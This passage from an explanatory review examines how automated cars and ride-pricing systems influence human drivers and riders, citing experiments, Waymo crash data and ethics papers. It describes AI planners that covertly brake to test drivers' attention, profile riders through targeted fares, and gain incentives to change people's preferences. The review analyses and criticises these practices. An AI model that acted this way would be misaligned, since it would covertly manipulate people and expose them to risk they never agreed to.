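The larger study by Broaddus and colleagues showed that reactions also depend on the automated car's driving style. Measurements of how people respond to a company's cars could therefore become outdated after a software update, or after people have shared the road with the cars for a few months.

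### Choosing routes at different fares

Bıyık and colleagues tested their fares on 21 people aged 19 to 60. To get a range of preferences, they recruited people in three US states, two Turkish cities, São Paulo and Singapore. Each participant answered 40 questions chosen by the system, each offering a choice of four roads or walking. No one picked a road when another was faster and no more expensive, or cheaper and no slower, which suggests that they read the questions carefully.

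The researchers used these answers to set fares for five networks, each with four roads between 1.8 and 78 kilometres long. They then offered the same people the resulting routes and fares, along with the option of walking, and each person made one choice per network. To calculate the traffic, the researchers treated the participants as representative of all riders, so each one stood for about 5% of rider demand.

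No human drivers took part. The researchers calculated where human-driven cars would go, assuming that they would settle into whichever selfish pattern gave the lowest average latency. This assumption favours the method, since real drivers may settle into a worse pattern.

The table compares the predictions with what happened when participants chose. It uses the case numbers from the 2021 paper, which lists the last two cases in the opposite order from *The Green Choice*. Flow is in cars per second and includes human-driven cars, profit is in dollars per second, and latency is the average in seconds. Both benchmarks assume the same flow as the actual result. The best possible latency also assumes fully altruistic riders.

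| Case | Flow, predicted / actual | Profit, predicted / actual | Actual latency | Best selfish equilibrium | Best possible latency | Reduction from selfish equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 / 1.04 | 11.11 / 3.85 | 283 | 502 | 241 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.56 / 1.50 | 4.50 / 3.95 | 537 | 562 | 469 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 / 1.30 | 4.59 / 3.99 | 958 | 1,757 | 942 | 45% |
| 4 | 1.55 / 1.60 | 40.01 / 49.33 | 2,580 | 2,720 | 2,579 | 5% |
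| 5 | 1.24 / 1.20 | 48.48 / 46.32 | 2,090 | 4,194 | 2,079 | 50% |

The fares reduced latency in all five networks. In case 5, they cut the average trip from 70 minutes to 35. The reductions in cases 2 and 4 look similarly small but have different causes. In case 4, selfish routing wasted little time, and the fares achieved almost all of the possible improvement. In case 2, they achieved only about a quarter of what was possible.

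In case 1, the model predicted that 0.24 potential riders per second would walk, but the participants' choices implied 0.86, and profit was about a third of the predicted amount. The roads in this network were fairly short, and most participants preferred walking to paying. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the learned reward functions had not estimated the probabilities of these choices accurately.

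Latency still fell by 44% in case 1 because the comparison covers only the cars that travelled and leaves out the people who walked. The researchers count the reduced demand as a success, since no selfish equilibrium could have carried all 1.9 cars per second that wanted to travel. With fully altruistic riders, however, the network could have carried everyone in an average of 421 seconds.

The model's failure in case 1 is more serious than one miss in five suggests, because that case was probably the hardest test of whether it could predict who would decline a ride. Walking was the only alternative to taking a car, and walking 78 kilometres would take more than 15 hours. Participants had little choice but to ride on long routes, so the model was very unlikely to be wrong about how many would. Real riders would also have other alternatives, such as a bus, a competing service or their own car.

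With 21 participants, chance could explain the smaller errors in flow, because each participant accounts for about 5% of the riders, but it can't plausibly explain the error in case 1. Profit also fell short of the prediction in four of the five cases, and *The Green Choice* reports that participants' choices often left it below the required minimum. A company that relied on these predictions would have to accept lower profits or change its fares.

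Bıyık and colleagues report totals for each network, which don't show how well the model predicted individual choices. If the model predicted that ten particular people would take a road and ten others took it instead, the flow would still match the prediction. The participants who chose the routes had also supplied the answers used to set the fares, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for new customers.

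Participants made each choice only once, using the planned travel times. The average latency was about 5% higher than planned in case 2 and 4% higher in case 3. Regular riders would notice such delays and might switch routes, which would change the traffic again. In rare cases, too many participants picked the same road, and the researchers had to move some of them, occasionally to a slower road with no discount. Real customers would probably object to being moved.

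A travel app that only gives advice has to predict instead whether people will change their plans without payment. The model by Mohan and colleagues, which relied on personal facts such as income, explained little of the variation in their survey of Los Angeles drivers. *The Green Choice* argues that guesses based on such facts would be unreliable because choices also depend on traits that are hard to measure. The survey result fits this argument but doesn't show that learning from each person's own answers works better, since the survey measured individual willingness and the pricing study measured total traffic.

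### What small simulator studies can miss

Participants in the driving simulators could not get hurt, and those in the route experiments did not have to pay a fare or arrive late. The lack of real consequences could bias the results in either direction. Real danger would probably make drivers yield more often to a car that cuts in, so the simulator results may understate the car's influence. Real danger may also make drivers brake or swerve in panic, which would make cutting in unsafe. In the route experiments, people who said they would walk to save a fare might change their minds if it were raining.

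The driving participants were also young. Those in the probing study were all 26 or under, and the average age of the in-person drivers in the adaptation experiment was about 25. Older drivers tend to react more slowly, and a car that used a model of younger drivers could misclassify a slow reaction as inattention.

Ten people can be enough to detect a large average effect, such as drivers slowing down when a car merges in front of them, but detecting rare reactions requires far larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drivers would react dangerously to a nudge, researchers would need to test about 3,000 drivers and see no dangerous reactions.

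The experiments also cover very little of the time people would spend around these cars. Participants in Sagheb and colleagues' study met the car 36 times, and a commuter who met two such cars a day would reach that number in 18 days.

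## Observations from public roads and live services

Field studies can follow thousands of drivers who never volunteered for an experiment and whose own cars and safety are at stake. They can also cover enough driving to record rare events such as crashes, which small simulator studies can't. But researchers who observe ordinary traffic don't decide which driver meets which car, so it is harder to tell what caused a driver's reaction.

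Field studies also capture unplanned effects. An automated car can change how the person behind it drives just by being slow or steady, whether or not its software predicts that person's reaction. Most of the evidence from public roads concerns these side effects rather than influence that a company or city intended.

### Closer following and tighter cut-ins

In October 2026, Yueying Chu, Peng Liu, Ying Gao and Zhigang Xu published *Automated vehicles drive safer but induce riskier behavior in human drivers in car-following scenarios* in Communications Engineering. As Lott reports in The Epoch Times, they found from recorded driving that automated vehicles followed other cars more safely and smoothly than people did. Human drivers behind the automated vehicles drove more slowly, which the researchers counted as safer, but also kept shorter gaps, which they counted as riskier. Automated vehicles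 also left larger gaps in front of them, which other drivers were more likely to cut into. Lott does not report the sizes of these effects.

The researchers' best explanation for the tailgating is that automated vehicles vary their speed less, so the people behind them feel comfortable following more closely. This comfort is only partly justified. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. At 54 km/h, that is 22.5 metres for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, whatever kind of car is in front. A driver behind a steadier car will need that room less often, but will still need all of it when the car brakes hard for a pedestrian.

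Using Waymo's public driving data, Lu, Tan and Zhang found in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior* that people drove more steadily behind automated cars, but followed them no more or less safely. They attribute the steadier driving to the automated cars varying their speed less, which gave the drivers behind fewer changes to react to.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, also used recordings from Waymo's cars, which track both the Waymo and the road users around it. In 25,906 nine-second recordings, they found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of another human-driven car.

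| At the moment of cutting in | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers cutting in typically left a Waymo about 2 metres less room than they left a human driver, although they made fewer of the tightest cut-ins. The difference remained at similar speeds, with a median gap of 7.51 metres for the Waymo and 9.25 metres for human drivers. Over the next two seconds, the Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h to restore the gap, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

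Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger speed advantage as a sign that drivers expect a Waymo to accommodate them. But in 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the gap wasn't closing when the driver entered the lane, apparently because the driver was usually faster than the Waymo. A driver who is pulling away needs less room, so some of these short gaps were probably ordinary overtaking.

The figures also don't show that people cut in on Waymos more often than on other cars. The researchers counted 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars, but each recording has one Waymo and may have many other cars, so this ratio reveals little about how likely any one car is to be cut in on.

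To allow for the shorter gaps, the researchers recommend that automated cars plan for at least 2 metres of extra room when there is traffic in the next lane. This may partly undo the benefit, because a car that drops back to get more room also gives the next driver more room to cut in, the side effect that Chu and colleagues describe.

### Separating the driver's reaction from the situation

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may accept shorter gaps around an automated car because they know it will give way, and exploit that, while others may have learned that it brakes reliably and so feel safe closer to it. They also acknowledge that the Waymo's tendency to hang back may create the openings in which people accept short gaps, so shorter gaps don't necessarily mean that people treat the car differently.

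Researchers have the same difficulty with car-following. *Beyond behavioural change*, a 2024 analysis of driving data from Lyft's automated cars, tested three explanations for the shorter gaps behind those cars and found that all three contributed. A comparison of average gaps therefore doesn't measure how much people have changed their driving.

The average can change even when nobody drives differently. In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), adding automated trucks cut the share of following time that people spent at short gaps from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because people were behind a truck more often and kept further back from trucks, not because they had become more careful.

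An experiment can get around this by changing one thing about a car and leaving the rest alone. Researchers routinely do this in simulators. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, for example, varied a lead car's appearance separately from its driving style in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*. Such experiments are much rarer on public roads. The best example is *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In 2019, the researchers drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland highways, either looking ordinary or fitted with a roof pod, "self-driving" lettering on its sides and rear, and an illuminated sign showing whether the automation was on or off.

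The researchers also varied how the car drove. On half the trips, the driver steered by hand and let the speed drift as high as 5 mph over the limit. On the other half, the car's driver-assistance system kept it centred in its lane and at or below the limit, while the driver kept their hands out of sight. The table combines both driving styles. Each percentage is out of the drivers who could have behaved that way, such as those who passed or followed the car.

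| What nearby drivers did | No signs | "Self-driving" signs |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over 2 seconds while passing | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Followed less than 1 second behind for at least 20 seconds | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Cut in less than 0.6 seconds ahead | 11.8% | 13.5% |

The first two differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the last two are not statistically significant. Driving style made no significant difference to tailgating or cut-ins either. With the signs on the car, drivers tailgated less when the display showed that the automation was on (9.8%) than when it showed it was off (14.1%). One would expect the opposite if people exploited automated cars, although this is one significant result among many comparisons.

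This is good evidence against a large effect of the label alone. A modest effect is still possible, because with 1,300 cars entering the lane, the true increase in cut-ins could be as high as about 5 percentage points. The signs also distracted drivers. Nearly a third of those passing looked away from the road ahead for more than two seconds, and Jenness and colleagues cite research linking glances of that length to crashes. The observer who judged the glances from the back seat knew which signs were showing, but bias is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

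The Maryland result is also weak evidence about drivers who have had time to learn how self-driving cars behave. Nobody was testing such cars in the area in 2019, so most of these drivers had probably never encountered one. In a Dutch field test that Alhuraish and colleagues cite, 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car presented as automated, but they knew they were in an experiment and had been told how such cars behave. Drivers in San Francisco have encountered thousands of real self-driving cars. If they have learned to take advantage of them, a one-off encounter in Maryland would not show it.

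### Crashes involving Waymo's cars

Tailgating and cut-ins matter mainly because they can cause crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS is a research body funded by car insurers.

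Companies' crash records are not directly comparable with those of human drivers. For most of this period, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside, whereas people fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of all 736 reported crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about 22% of them. Of this 22%, 64 crashes involved Waymo's driverless cars, which drove about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.3 per million miles.

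That is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places and years. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on very little driving. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

Waymos rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, and were rear-ended at a rate 40% lower. Earlier analyses of crash reports found that automated cars were especially prone to being hit from behind, and this is still true as a share of their crashes. If Waymo's overall crash rate is 32% of the human rate and its rate of being rear-ended is 60%, then being rear-ended makes up nearly twice as large a share of its crashes as it does of human drivers' crashes. But a Waymo is less likely per mile to be hit from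 behind than a human-driven car.

Waymo's own figures for crashes with a reported injury follow the same pattern. Its cars had 10 of these crashes at intersections, compared with about 262 expected for human drivers over the same distance. They had 57 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 102 expected for human drivers, a reduction of only 44%. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's total, compared with 16% of the human benchmark.

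So whatever people do behind a Waymo, it hasn't made Waymos more likely to be rear-ended than other cars. It could still be doing harm, since the rate might have been even lower if people had kept their usual distance. The comparison also covers only crashes that involved a Waymo. If Waymos change how other people drive, they could contribute to crashes that may never appear in the company's reports, such as when a driver swerves around a hesitant Waymo and hits somebody else.

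Safety researchers can't yet repeat this for the rest of the industry because companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand won't be practical as fleets grow.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

In 2025, after the period covered by the crash study, Waymo changed how its cars drive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian in the crosswalk, Marc Schreiber, had cleared its front end. Schreiber guessed that the company had made its cars more aggressive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive".

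Ludwick gave two reasons for the change: the company needed it to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and cars that are too passive disrupt traffic for everyone else. The second reason fits Understanding AI's finding that Waymo's own mistakes in serious crashes were nearly always due to excessive caution. The Wall Street Journal also spoke to a passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because she had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. She now thinks they handle the area at least as well as an Uber driver.

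The complaints go beyond style. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists illegal U-turns, hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings and slowing at stop signs without stopping, as well as quicker overtaking and tighter passes around obstacles. Some of this is normal driving in a busy city, but a pedestrian who expects a Waymo to wait until the crosswalk is empty, because it always used to, may be caught off guard by an update that nobody announced to pedestrians.

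None of this shows that Waymo's cars plan around other people's reactions the way Sadigh's did. A company can make a car more assertive without modelling how other drivers will respond, by having it accept smaller gaps or wait less before moving, and the manoeuvres would look much the same from the street.

To support research on forecasting how interacting road users will move, Waymo released the dataset that Alhuraish and colleagues used. It has also helped to develop a model of how human drivers brake and swerve to avoid a collision, such as when a car ahead brakes suddenly or an oncoming car enters the lane, according to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026). The use that IO+ reports is to test Waymo's cars by comparing them with human drivers, rather than to choose the cars' next moves. Forecasting what a driver will do is also different from planning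 to change it.

A company could fairly easily collect better evidence about the effect on other drivers. It could install a more assertive setting on a random half of its cars in one city, then compare how often drivers around each group braked hard, cut in or changed lanes. Both groups would face the same streets and drivers, so any difference would be due to the software. Field researchers outside the company can't run this kind of experiment, and simulators can only imitate it.

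Some companies let customers choose how the car drives. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max to its driver-assistance system, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing Hurry profile. The driver still has to supervise the car. Tesla describes how the car drives but does not say whether the system predicts how other drivers will respond.

A profile like this is a very simple way to learn a preference, since the driver states it directly by picking from a menu. However, it captures only the preference of the driver, who saves time, and not the preferences of the people who have to brake for the extra lane changes.

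### Smoothing traffic on Interstate 24

In a clearer case of planned influence, researchers put about 100 partly automated cars into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. They wanted to reduce phantom traffic jams, which form without a crash or a bottleneck. Researchers in Japan had shown how this happens by asking about 20 people to drive around a circular track at a constant speed (Fortune, 2022). The traffic soon became stop-and-go. When one driver slows slightly, the next slows a little more to be safe, and the slowdown grows as it travels backward.

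An equipped car can interrupt this by holding a steadier speed and letting the gap ahead of it widen and narrow as traffic changes speed. The drivers behind it then have less to react to, and most will never know that the car in front was part of an experiment. Lu and colleagues found the same mechanism as a side effect in the Waymo data, whereas the Tennessee experiment set out to produce it.

Daniel Work, a Vanderbilt University engineer who helped run the test, said shortly afterwards that the cars had eased rush-hour congestion. Work also expected less stop-and-go driving to save fuel and reduce pollution. This is weak evidence that the method works on a real motorway, because it is an early judgement by one of the experimenters and not an effect measured against a comparison group.

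Measuring the effect would be difficult. On a road that carries 6,000 vehicles an hour, for example, 100 cars spread over an hour make up less than 2% of the traffic. Weather, crashes and the day of the week can easily change rush-hour speeds by more than such a small group would. Researchers could keep the same cars on the road, switch the control system on and off on randomly chosen days, and compare the two sets of days, but they would need many more days than a short trial provides.

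Other drivers might also undo some of the benefit by cutting into the gap that an equipped car leaves to absorb a slowdown. Each time one does, the car has to drop back again. This couldn't happen on the circular track in Japan, which had only one lane.

### Road charges and suggested routes

Prices and route suggestions can influence far more trips than 100 cars can. New York has charged drivers to enter the most congested part of Manhattan since January 2025. Unlike the fares in *The Green Choice*, the charge doesn't depend on individual travellers' learned preferences. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, a state body, sets it by vehicle type and time of day and publishes it in advance. Drivers who value their time highly pay for a faster trip, others can take the subway, and nobody has to reveal more than that choice.

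A charge on a whole district is hard to evaluate because every driver there faces it at once. Comparing traffic before and after would count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the charge. Researchers can use other cities as a comparison group. For example, if traffic fell by 10% in the charged district and by 3% in similar cities without a charge, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 7 percentage points. Nearby streets would make a worse comparison group because some drivers use them to avoid the charge, which would add traffic there and make the charge look more effective than it was.

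Navigation apps influence which routes drivers take without charging anyone. Google Maps, for example, marks the route with the lowest estimated fuel use, and can select that route by default when it takes about as long as the fastest one. This is a gentler version of what COPTER does, since the app changes only the route, not the means of transport.

The effect of a default like this is easy to overestimate. If 60% of drivers take the lower-emission route when the app selects it, but 50% would have taken it anyway, the app has changed only one trip in ten. Counting every trip on the suggested route as a success would overstate the effect sixfold. An app company can measure the difference by selecting the lower-emission route for a random sample of trips and the fastest route for the rest. But the result would apply only at the current scale. If most drivers followed the suggestion, the suggested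 road could fill up, and each car would save less fuel.

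## Ethical arguments about influencing the people modelled

A navigation app influences someone's decision when it preselects a fuel-saving route, and so does a car that brakes to see whether the driver behind is awake. Few people would object to the app, but many would probably object to the car. An ethical account of this research has to explain why. It also has to cover both riders, who chose to deal with a company, and nearby drivers, who didn't.

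### The case for influence

Human drivers influence one another all the time. Sadigh's case for planned influence and the 2016 probing study by Sadigh and colleagues both start from an ordinary lane change. In the study's opening example, a driver can't tell whether the person alongside would brake, and nudges over to find out. If people may do this, it is hard to see why a car shouldn't be allowed to merely because software chose the move.

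The comparison works for a single encounter but less well for a fleet. A person who nudges into a lane shares the risk of a collision, while an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to get hurt. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* suggests that designers might make cars more courteous than human drivers, particularly when the cars carry no passengers. A fleet can also repeat a test far more often than a person can. If 1,000 cars each probed ten drivers a day, they would carry out 3.65 million probes a year. If one driver in 100,000 reacted dangerously, there would be about 36 dangerous reactions a year.

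Another argument is that a car affects people even if its designers ignore those effects. For example, a car that waits indefinitely for a gap makes the drivers behind it brake or go around. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this argument about AI systems in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They expect most systems that deal with people to affect what those people want, whether or not the designers intend it, and think preventing harm requires modelling that effect.

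This is a good reason to predict how drivers will react, but it doesn't justify rewarding a car for getting a particular reaction. Software can do the first without the second. For example, the car built by Fisac and colleagues predicts a driver's response but doesn't calculate how much further the driver would give way under pressure, so it drives less aggressively.

Less congestion sometimes benefits everyone. In the four-road network, nobody's trip took longer with altruistic riders than in the best selfish equilibrium. But this depends on the cars' objective. According to *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025), autonomous cars that choose routes in their own interest may form coalitions. These can lengthen trips for human drivers, who can't join, and for autonomous cars left out. Psarou and colleagues found that selfish autonomous cars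 lengthened human drivers' trips at every tested share of autonomous cars in traffic.

Even altruistic cars may not reduce delay at first. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, the reduction began later when vehicles had different behavioural preferences than when they all had the same ones. Until it begins, riders who accept a worse trip for everyone's sake don't reduce the total delay.

### When influence becomes manipulation

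*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) finds that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training, even if it never learns to do so. All the acts in the table below involve such an incentive, so the table compares them on intent, covertness and harm. It also shows whether each act bypasses the person's reasoning, which some definitions of manipulation require.

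Carroll, Chan and colleagues use or report definitions of intent, covertness and harm. A system intends an effect if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective. Influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is harmful if the person influenced would have been better off on balance without it.

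| Act | Intended? | Covert? | Bypasses reasoning? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edging into a lane | Yes, if the car plans on the driver braking | No | Only if it is too sudden to think about | Slightly, through delay |
| Backing up so that someone goes first | Yes | No | No | No, the driver saves time |
| Braking to test attention | Yes | Yes, the purpose is hidden | Yes, if the driver brakes by reflex | Yes, through delay and risk |
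| Discounting a slow route | Yes | Partly | No | Not if the rider prefers the new offer |

Braking to test attention can count as manipulation under every definition, while backing up counts only under the definition based on intent. Whether the other two acts count depends on the definition used.

Intent is hard to establish for most AI systems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe Ashton's definition, which has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. Checking these can require access to the system's objective and its model of the world, which many trained systems don't represent in a readable form. The leader–follower planner represents both explicitly. It compares many plans, observes the driver braking, predicts that braking and scores higher because of it, so it meets all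 four conditions. A car that accepts smaller gaps could make much the same move without intending the driver's reaction.

Intent alone doesn't make influence wrong. For example, a car that signals a turn because it predicts that others will make room intends their reaction. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to calling all intentional influence manipulative, because teaching software would then count as manipulative for changing what students believe. They also cite Baron's view that manipulators need only aim at a result and be reckless about how they get it. This could apply to designers who reward a car for slowing someone down and leave the method to the optimiser.

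Many definitions rely on covertness instead. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. They consider the threat to the person's autonomy a deeper harm than any financial loss. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines manipulation by AI systems as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them.

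Braking to test attention fits the 2026 definition well, because the driver behind sees the brake lights and will probably assume that something is in the road. The discount is harder to classify. Riders see the fare and know that a low price is meant to attract them, but they may not know that the service has estimated their value of time or wants them off the faster road. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find it unclear which facts a person must be unaware of for influence to be covert. An honest discount probably isn't manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, even if part of its purpose is hidden, because it doesn't exploit a weakness in the rider's decision-making.

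Influence can also be manipulative when it isn't hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and threats to sulk among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. A car that keeps inching into an intersection until another driver yields is using a tactic close to nagging. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good indicator of manipulation, but warns that relying on it can be counterproductive.

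Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify influence that a person notices as persuasion if the person accepts it and as coercion if they don't. On this view, a car that edges in front of an unwilling driver is coercing the driver. The 2016 car that blocked two lanes also fits a definition of coercion they take from Wood, since it left the driver with only one acceptable option. An act may therefore be unacceptable even if it isn't manipulation.

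Whether an act bypasses reasoning can depend on speed. The leader–follower model assumes that drivers weigh their options, so in the model the car only changes which option is best. A real driver with half a second to avoid a collision reacts by reflex. Edging into a lane can therefore give another driver time to think in slow traffic but not on a motorway. Testing whether an act bypasses reasoning also misses deception that works through a person's reasoning. If a service understated how long the slow route takes, a rider could compare the times and prices sensibly and still make the wrong choice.

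*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes an influential account of manipulation as trickery, in which manipulators try to get people to believe, want or feel things that the manipulators think they shouldn't. This would cover the understated travel time, and perhaps a driver who brakes for a hazard that doesn't exist. The paper argues that even this account fails in the most important cases. The account is also hard to apply to a planner, which has no opinion about what drivers should believe, so any trickery would have to lie in the designers' intentions.

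Judging harm requires a baseline. In the earlier pricing example, cutting the slow fare by $2 and raising the fast fare by $2 moved the same number of riders to the slow route when nobody could decline the ride. Compared with the original fares, the discount leaves no rider paying more for the same route, while the increase makes everyone who stays on the fast route pay $2 more. But a company that set its original fares too high could describe almost any later fare as a discount.

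Delay raises the same problem. Psarou and colleagues' measure counts all the delay a car's presence causes. If it instead compared the car's route with another the car could have taken, it would count only the delay from choosing the worse route. Braking to test a driver's attention is the hardest of the four acts to defend because it harms the driver on almost any baseline, unless the car uses what it learns to protect them.

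### Consent from riders and from strangers

Riders can look at the fares and decline, which makes their consent meaningful if they have a tolerable alternative. Someone whose only alternative is a 15-hour walk hardly has a choice. The service proposed by Bıyık and colleagues also learns how much each rider dislikes the alternative, and a less benevolent company could use this to work out how much it could charge before the rider left.

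Fares also affect people who never see them. When riders change roads, human drivers change roads in response, without having accepted any offer.

Nearby drivers have even less say over probing. Sadigh and colleagues call for research on whether "end-users" accept it, but the driver in the next lane isn't a user of the car. Anyone who drives arguably consents to other drivers' ordinary maneuvers, such as edging over because they need the lane, since drivers expect these and know how to respond. That consent is a weaker justification for edging over as a test, because agreeing to brake for real hazards doesn't imply agreeing to brake for hazards that a company creates to collect information.

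A better defence is that drivers would agree if asked. Many might accept a slight nudge if the car kept its distance after finding them distracted, as it did in the 2016 tests. They would have less reason to accept a nudge that only helped a passenger arrive sooner. Researchers could survey drivers, but general approval wouldn't mean that each driver a car tests had consented. The car's passenger shares the risk and may not know about the test either.

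### Equal prices and unequal delays

Bıyık and colleagues adopt equal fares for fairness. Equal fares stop the service from charging someone more because it knows they are in a hurry, but they don't spread the delay evenly.

In the earlier example, 23% of the riders who value time and 82% of those who value money take the 30-minute route instead of paying $4 more for the 20-minute one. The average trip therefore takes about 22 minutes for riders who value time and 28 minutes for those who value money.

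One reply is that riders in the second group prefer it this way, since they can pay $4 more and arrive sooner. This is convincing if they have time to spare. But the model measures only how much someone will pay to save time, and people may refuse to pay because they have little money. The model could produce the same estimate for someone who would lose wages by arriving late but can't spare $4 as for someone with a free afternoon.

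Raising fares also deters more of the riders who value money. If riders of both kinds could walk, an option with a score of −6, then 43% of those who value time and 15% of those who value money would do so at the original fares. Adding $4 to both fares would raise these shares to 63% and 57%, deterring about one in five of the first group and two in five of the second.

A planner that puts a low weight on flow can set very high fares. Bıyık and colleagues (2021) note that some other researchers maximise social welfare, but say they couldn't adopt this objective directly because riders value price and latency differently. This is a real difficulty, since adding up welfare requires deciding how much a dollar matters to different people. But choosing a weight on flow is also a judgement about whose interests matter, and the method gives the people affected no say in it.

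The burden also falls on riders instead of human drivers. In the altruistic benchmark, human drivers get to use the quickest road for free. This favours people who own a car over people who depend on the service.

The service could return some of the money. If it raised the fast fare by $2 and gave every rider $2 back, riders would pay the same as if it had cut the slow fare by $2. But people who walked would get nothing unless the service paid them too, and a refund doesn't help someone who needed to arrive on time.

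### Discounts that profile the rider

Bıyık and colleagues suggest offering particular riders special rates to learn about them, which would break the rule of equal prices. In 2019, they limited the exception to "a few times for some small portion of the users". They repeated the proposal in 2021 but called the offers promotions. The service would choose the rates based on what it expects to learn from riders' responses, so the lowest fares wouldn't necessarily go to the riders who need them most.

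In defence of the proposal, the exception is small, riders can decline, and anyone who gets a lower fare saves money. But if the service hides the purpose of the offer, riders can't weigh the saving against the value of the information they give up. The special rates might also be unusually high, because riders' responses to high fares can be just as informative. The service could also keep using the profile long after the discount ends.

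The pricing method can work without the proposal. If all riders see the same fares, the planner needs to know how preferences are distributed among them, but not which rider has which preferences. The same two papers suggest more open ways to learn this, such as studying a few people or asking each new user a set of questions. A service could pay volunteers to answer the questions, then delete their names before setting fares. The volunteers might differ from other riders, which would make the fares less accurate. But the main commercial reason to keep a profile of each named rider is to treat riders differently later.

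### When influence changes what people want

The influence may also change people's preferences. For example, probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, and a rider who often takes a slow route may come to prefer it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues represent this with a reward function for the person that can change between steps, partly because of what the AI system does. If no single policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have, the designer has to decide which reward function counts. The researchers call this situation normatively ambiguous.

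Suppose a rider lets a service choose the route. At first, the rider values a slow ride 2 points less than a fast one. After five slow rides, the rider has got used to working in the car and values a slow ride 1 point more than a fast one. The table shows the total value of taking only slow rides, compared with taking only fast ones.

| Preferences that count | 10 rides | 20 rides |
|---|---|---|
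| The rider's original preferences | −20 | −40 |
| The rider's preferences at the time of each ride | −5 | +5 |
| The rider's preferences at the end | +10 | +20 |

A service that judged each ride by the rider's preferences at the time would choose fast rides if it planned ten rides ahead and slow rides if it planned twenty ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for a class of problems with two possible reward functions. If the person can be satisfied more fully after being changed than before, a system that judges outcomes this way and plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change the person.

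Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can also leave the long-term harms of influence out of the plan. The researchers give the example of clickbait, which gets attention now but loses the user's trust later. Similarly, a car that plans only a few seconds ahead can benefit from cutting in today without taking into account that the driver may refuse to make room next month.

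Using only the original preferences can hold people to choices they have outgrown, although it seems safer. A student who once chose cheap, slow rides might keep getting them after starting a well-paid job. This objective may even reward the system for stopping people's preferences from changing. Using only the final preferences lets the system ignore objections people had before their preferences changed.

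Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. One of their own proposals allows influence only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Backing up to let someone go first would probably pass, since patient and aggressive drivers both benefit. The slow rides would fail because they are worse under the rider's original preferences. The researchers acknowledge that in many settings only inaction would pass.

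Inaction is also hard to define for a car on the road, because holding its speed, slowing down and stopping all affect the driver behind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues advise extra caution about influence in such settings.

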